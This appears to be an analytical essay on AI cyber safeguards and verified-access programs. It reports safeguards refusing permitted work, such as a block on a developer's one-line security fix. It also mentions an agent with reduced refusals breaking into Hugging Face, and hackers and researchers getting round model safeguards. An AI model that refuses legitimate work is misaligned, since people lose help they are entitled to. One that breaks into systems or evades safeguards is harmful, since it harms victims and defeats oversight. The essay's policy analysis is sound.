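Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that is also used to make methamphetamine. They limited how much each customer could buy and made shops keep it out of reach, and most also required identification. People who make methamphetamine have to plan and expect to profit, so these laws were a harder test of friction than limits meant to prevent impulsive acts.

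Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the different starting dates to separate the laws' effects from national trends. Because of the laws, police discovered 36% fewer methamphetamine labs, and production capacity within a state fell by an estimated 26%. But the drug didn't become more expensive or less pure. The share of workers who tested positive didn't change either, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about a tenth.

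Imports are the likely explanation. American officials estimated that smaller domestic labs supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine used in the country in 2004. Cutting that supply by 26% would remove about 9% of the total, which producers in Mexico could replace. Seizures at the Mexican border rose by 19% from 2004 to 2006. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* reports that Mexican cartels still make the drug for the American market.

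Even the fall in labs was partly temporary. Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?* reports 24,155 discoveries of labs, dump sites and equipment in 2004, 6,951 in 2007 and 15,314 in 2010. Producers had adopted a new method and recruited groups of people to buy the medicine for them. Recruiting buyers gets around a limit on each customer, but it takes organisation, which someone acting on impulse doesn't have.

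A much larger obstacle hurt the methamphetamine trade for a while. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied a 1995 government crackdown on suppliers of the drug's ingredients. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The price was back to normal within four months, and most of the other measures were close to their earlier levels within eighteen. A delay that long can be valuable if the authorities use it to prepare a better defence.

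New Zealand went further and made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in 2011. Doctors rarely prescribed it for colds, so manufacturers let their approvals lapse and patients could no longer get the medicine at all. The Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2024) calls the effect on the methamphetamine market "limited and temporary", because suppliers imported more of the finished drug. Parliament reversed the restriction in April 2024.

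### The case for deliberate friction

The two medicines suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The obstacle falls mainly on harmful acts.
2. Some people who would do harm will not pay the cost of getting past it.
3. The substitutes available to them are worse or cost more.
4. The burden on everyone else is smaller than the harm prevented.

If all four are true, the obstacle is worth having even though determined people can get past it.

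The pack limit comes fairly close to hindering mainly harmful acts, because someone with a headache seldom needs more than one pack at a time. But harmless purchases vastly outnumber harmful ones, so most people who run into the limit probably mean no harm, such as those who take paracetamol every day for chronic pain. The rules on pseudoephedrine affected everyone with a cold who wanted it. It may be more realistic to aim for an obstacle that hinders a harmful act more than a harmless one.

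Even if most people with harmful aims give up, those who persist may do most of the damage. Suppose an obstacle stops 90 of 100 would-be attackers, but the other 10 would have caused 95% of the harm. The obstacle then prevents only 5% of the harm, and a provider that judged it by the number of people deterred would greatly overestimate its effect. This is less of a problem for paracetamol, where each overdose mainly endangers one person, than for methamphetamine, where one large producer can replace many small ones.

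Substitutes explain much of the difference between the two cases. Overdoses of ibuprofen, which the 1998 law didn't cover, rose by 27% in the second and third years, but this had little or no effect on deaths because ibuprofen is much less dangerous. Methamphetamine users could get an imported drug that was just as good. Substitutes can also improve after a law takes effect. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites official figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015. An obstacle that works when it is introduced may therefore need testing again later.

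For paracetamol, the burden on shoppers seems small compared with the harm prevented. Given the average pack sizes before and after the law, 580 million tablets a year would require about 7.6 million more packs than before. If each extra pack takes a shopper a minute to buy, that adds up to about 127,000 hours a year. Even on the pessimistic estimate of 320 deaths prevented over 11¼ years, this is about 4,500 hours of shoppers' time for each death prevented, less than one year of a person's waking life.

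Small burdens on millions of people are easy to miss or undervalue in such sums. Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, had people choose between imaginary cold remedies with different prices and restrictions. On average, a box had to be $9.68 cheaper to make up for being kept behind the counter, and $14.17 cheaper if it needed a prescription. Across the country, that would come to about $550 million or $810 million a year, respectively.

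Participants made these choices in an online survey, and people may care less about walking to the counter when they have a cold. Participants also preferred medicines with a purchase limit, which suggests that some of them were not thinking only about their own convenience. The restrictions did have benefits, since home labs can cause fires, leave toxic waste and endanger children. But $550 million a year is a high cost for a policy that had no measurable effect on how many people used the drug.

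An AI safeguard that relies on this argument would have to satisfy all four premises. It would have to hinder harmful requests more than harmless ones. This is difficult in computer security, where attackers and defenders often ask the same questions, which is one reason to check users' identities instead of their wording. The safeguard would also have to make some people with harmful aims give up. An hour's delay might stop someone who asks in a rage for help frightening a former partner, but not a group that has spent months preparing an attack. The alternatives available to these people would have to be worse, so the provider should test whether an uncensored open-weight model gives the same help. Finally, the provider would have to estimate how much harm the safeguard prevents and compare it with the time and answers that harmless users lose, including users who leave without complaining.

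## Verified access to cyber and biology capabilities

The text of a request often doesn't show whether a defender or an attacker wrote it, so OpenAI and Anthropic now also check who sent it. Under verified access, a provider checks a user's identity and work, then refuses fewer of their requests. OpenAI's program is Trusted Access for Cyber, now run under the name Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google has a similar program, Fairwind, in which vetted defenders can use a Gemini 4 model without its cyber safeguards.

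### What the two programs offer

Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers of access, in place since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access covers authorised test attacks and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews their applications with the US government.

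OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for test attacks and exploits. They correspond roughly to Anthropic's first two.

| | Defense Access and Daybreak Blue | Red Team Access and Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Anthropic's target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic's limit on users | None by default | 75 |
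| OpenAI models that refuse less | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Also newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialised cyber models |

OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives no target time for a decision.

Some requests stay off limits for everyone. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, attacks that take a service offline, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which organisations must accept, forbids stealing passwords and breaking into systems without permission. Customers of either company need separate approval to use their access on behalf of clients. OpenAI has let a few large companies, including IBM and Cisco, build the models into security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

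Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This is a drawback for security teams, whose prompts may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations whose contracts stop the company from storing their data. Under the current rules, an organisation that already has such an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can keep it for internal work. OpenAI handles data storage separately, and approval for Daybreak doesn't include an exemption.

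### How an individual applies

Take a researcher who works alone and looks for flaws in open-source software. To get Daybreak Blue, the researcher goes through these steps:

1. On a paid account, the researcher turns on Advanced Account Security and registers two ways to sign in. One must be a physical security key, because OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager for this purpose.
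2. The researcher saves a set of recovery keys and signs in again. Passwords and emailed codes no longer work on the account.
3. The researcher completes an identity check. Applicants must be at least 18.
4. The researcher chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides. If it says yes, the researcher still has to turn Daybreak on before making a request in the Codex app, since the default is off.

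Anthropic requires less equipment from the same researcher but asks for similar personal information. The researcher shows a physical passport or other photo ID to a phone camera, may have to take a live selfie, describes the work and accepts the terms. On an individual plan, access then turns on automatically. If Anthropic declines the request, the researcher can reapply after seven days.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved by the afternoon. That was in the spring, when the program had a single level of access.

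Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work after approval. In September it sent an approved applicant an email, published by Fintable (2026), explaining how to report such mistakes. A staff member then reviews each reported block. The email also says that help with developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, stays blocked regardless of the applicant's status.

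### How much approval changes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
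| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Red raises the result from 1.5% to 95.0%, but only organisations can apply for it. A lone researcher who buys the key, shows the ID and passes every check reaches only 2.0%. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this barely changed the result, so nearly all of these refusals must come from the model's own training.

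The test doesn't measure what Blue is mainly for. A malware analyst may well get many more answers with it, because the filters it removes also block ordinary defensive work, but OpenAI published no comparable figure for such work. Blue members also get no reduction in refusals on the newest models, so they have to choose between a model that refuses less and a better one. Shao reports that in November OpenAI was extending early tests of its GPT-6 Astra model to more Blue members.

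A high completion rate is also good only if the right people are asking. One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three versions refused. Either a tester with a client's permission or a thief could use this tool. Nothing in the request's wording suggests a legitimate purpose, so the case for answering depends entirely on verifying who is asking.

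### Why providers set the filters tightly

The models have become good enough at hacking that one missed attacker could do a great deal of damage. According to Shao, researchers used OpenAI's latest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. The researchers wrote more than five times as many exploits as were produced in a July study using GPT-5.6 Sol. Cisco Talos observes that providers tighten restrictions as their models get better at this work, which means defenders lose help just as it becomes more valuable.

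Governments can also restrict who may use a provider's models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that the order restricted Fable 5 for foreign nationals and that Anthropic responded by disabling access. Anthropic may have had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. The models became available again on 1 July.

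The order followed reports that someone had bypassed Fable 5's protections, although Katie Moussouris said researchers had only asked the model to fix flawed code. Dozens of security leaders warned that the government's action could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios the action set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

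A company that has lost its best products for nearly three weeks has a strong motive to block anything that might look bad in a report about a jailbreak. But the order can't explain why Fable 5 was strict to begin with, because Anthropic launched it with the strict filters. The filters also didn't stay that strict. In September, some users could expect far fewer cyber interventions from Fable 5.1.

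### A developer who didn't apply

In November 2026, the product engineer Herman Õunapuu asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but when Õunapuu told it to go ahead, a safeguard stopped the work. He recounts this in an angry blog post, *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026). He knew about the verification program but objected to waiting days for a decision, handing over a passport and giving up control of his data to get permission to protect his own service. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

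Anthropic's help page supports part of Õunapuu's complaint. According to the page, users don't need verification to review code or patch known issues, which is what he was doing. His block was therefore a false positive on work that is supposed to be open to everyone, and an identity check is the wrong remedy for it. Anthropic's April form was also meant for people who were blocked while doing something they believed its policy allowed, so a block doesn't establish that the user broke a rule. When OpenAI announced its own program, it similarly warned that its filters might affect developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting them.

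Some of his other objections are weaker. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, and some organisations can keep their data exemptions. But even a smooth application makes little sense for someone who is rarely blocked. Suppose applying takes three hours, each wrongful block wastes 20 minutes, and approval ends the blocks. Avoiding nine blocks then makes up for the time spent applying. A security analyst who is wrongly blocked once a week recovers that time in about two months. A product engineer who is blocked twice a year needs four and a half years, and would be sensible to use another model.

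That is bad for security generally, because most software flaws are probably fixed by people like Õunapuu, who don't think of themselves as security professionals. More accurate filters would help them much more than a faster application form.

### Applicants whom the checks shut out

Some people do everything the provider asks and are still denied access, or lose it later. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports getting the welcome email for Daybreak Blue, using it for one day and then finding the account unverified. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* is by a user who had been a member since April. Their work email address wasn't eligible for the newly required security settings, so OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal one. The new account passed the identity check, but the user was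 then told that their identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible.

Forum posts can't show how common such cases are, but OpenAI has confirmed a problem of this kind. On its troubleshooting page, the company apologises for a verification error that led it to remove access from some Blue members, who then had to apply again with no guarantee of success. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Telling applicants which check they failed could help impostors prepare better for the next attempt. But honest applicants are left with an unexplained rejection and no real appeal, which is close to the opposite of what Tyler's research on fair procedure supports.

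Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and a defender who lives in one can't qualify however good their evidence is.

A small testing company can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but without an industry accreditation or similar credential it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and recent proof of its work. A person working alone can't meet the two-tester requirement. Under OpenAI's terms, an organisation must cover a third party's losses if somebody uses its approved access in breach of those terms, and the usual cap on a customer's liability doesn't apply. A bank can absorb that risk more easily than a firm of three people. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. This should help hospitals and water companies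 with the cost, but not with the liability.

Verification may even make things harder for people who remain unverified. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers ask a model for help with exploits, so one person in 101 is an attacker. Then 6,000 defenders get verified, along with two attackers who use false documents. Among verified users, only one in 3,001 is an attacker. The unverified group contains 4,000 defenders and 98 attackers, so about one in 42 is an attacker. The provider now has more reason to distrust unverified users, even though the 4,000 defenders are unverified only because they live in an ineligible country, work for a small firm or declined to show a passport.

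### Stolen accounts and borrowed identities

An attacker who can't pass the checks may try to take over the account of someone who has, which is why some of the more tiresome requirements exist. A fake website can't collect a physical security key, and a selfie taken on the spot is harder to fake than a passport scan is to steal. These requirements can also lock out legitimate users, since a Daybreak member who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose their whole ChatGPT account.

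Anthropic also requires organisations to replace, at least every seven days, the secret keys their software uses to connect to Claude. A key stolen at a random moment still works for three and a half days on average. Forced password changes had the same weakness, but a program can generate and replace the keys, so nobody has to remember them. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting these keys for Defense Access and require short-lived credentials that software obtains automatically.

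An identity check cannot detect an approved employee who decides to misuse the access, or a tester who lends an account to a friend. But it lets the provider know whom to cut off and report to the police, which may deter people with careers to lose. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Verifying a user's identity also doesn't show how the model will behave. The agent that broke into Hugging Face had reduced refusals, but no dishonest user was behind it. OpenAI therefore urges Daybreak members to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

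### Whether open-weight models defeat the purpose

Deliberate friction is worth having only if the people it stops can't easily get something just as good. Õunapuu thought they could, because criminals use models without safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos models irrelevant. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing security companies towards open-weight models they run themselves.

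The evidence on criminals is less one-sided. Cisco Talos studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed online and found that they mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The logs came partly from computers running Claude Code, Codex and similar tools, so they may overstate how much hackers rely on closed models, and careless hackers may differ from careful ones. Still, if open models were just as good for crime, so many criminals probably wouldn't use models from a company that can watch and ban them. The logs also showed these hackers easily getting round the safeguards.

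Identity checks are therefore easier to justify for tasks that open models can't do. Open models can already do much of the work of reviewing code, analysing malware and fixing known flaws, so a check on these tasks mostly burdens honest users. A check makes more sense for finding hundreds of unknown flaws in Linux. If no open model can yet match GPT-6 Cyber at this, limiting access to vetted teams gives them time to get the flaws fixed before attackers find them. The benefit lasts only until an open model catches up, and it depends on the teams using that time. Every few months, a provider could give the same tasks to the best open models and drop the identity check for any they can do.

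It would also help to know how well the checks distinguish honest applicants from impostors. In April, OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. Those figures indicate the program's size, but not how many honest applicants OpenAI turned away or how many approved accounts it later closed for misuse. A program that rejected 5% of honest applicants and admitted one impostor a year would be easy to defend, unlike one that rejected 40% and admitted fifty, yet both could have the same number of members.

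### Why biology is harder

Neither cyber program expands access to biology capabilities. Anthropic's verification leaves its biology safeguards unchanged in every tier, and OpenAI's other safeguards still apply to Daybreak members. For example, a vaccine company's security team can get approval to analyse malware on the laboratory's computers, but the company's virologists get the same refusals as any other customer.

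Biologists are in some ways easier to verify than security researchers, who may have only a laptop. Dangerous laboratory work usually needs a building, equipment and a safety committee, all of which a provider can confirm. These checks would still exclude students, retired scientists and people at poorly funded institutions, for much the same reasons that Anthropic's rules exclude a tester who works alone.

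Giving the wrong person access has longer-lasting consequences in biology than in computer security. Once a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, an exploit for it loses most of its value, so even a few months of restricted access can be worthwhile. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous don't lose their value this way. A thief who controlled a verified virologist's account for an afternoon might get everything they wanted, and closing the account afterward wouldn't take it back. A provider therefore has reason to demand more proof from users in biology, and to withhold some answers from everyone.

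Many people with biology questions shouldn't need an identity check, including the patients whose questions about blood tests Fable 5 now answers. A check might be worth the trouble for virology and toxicology, which Anthropic kept restricted.
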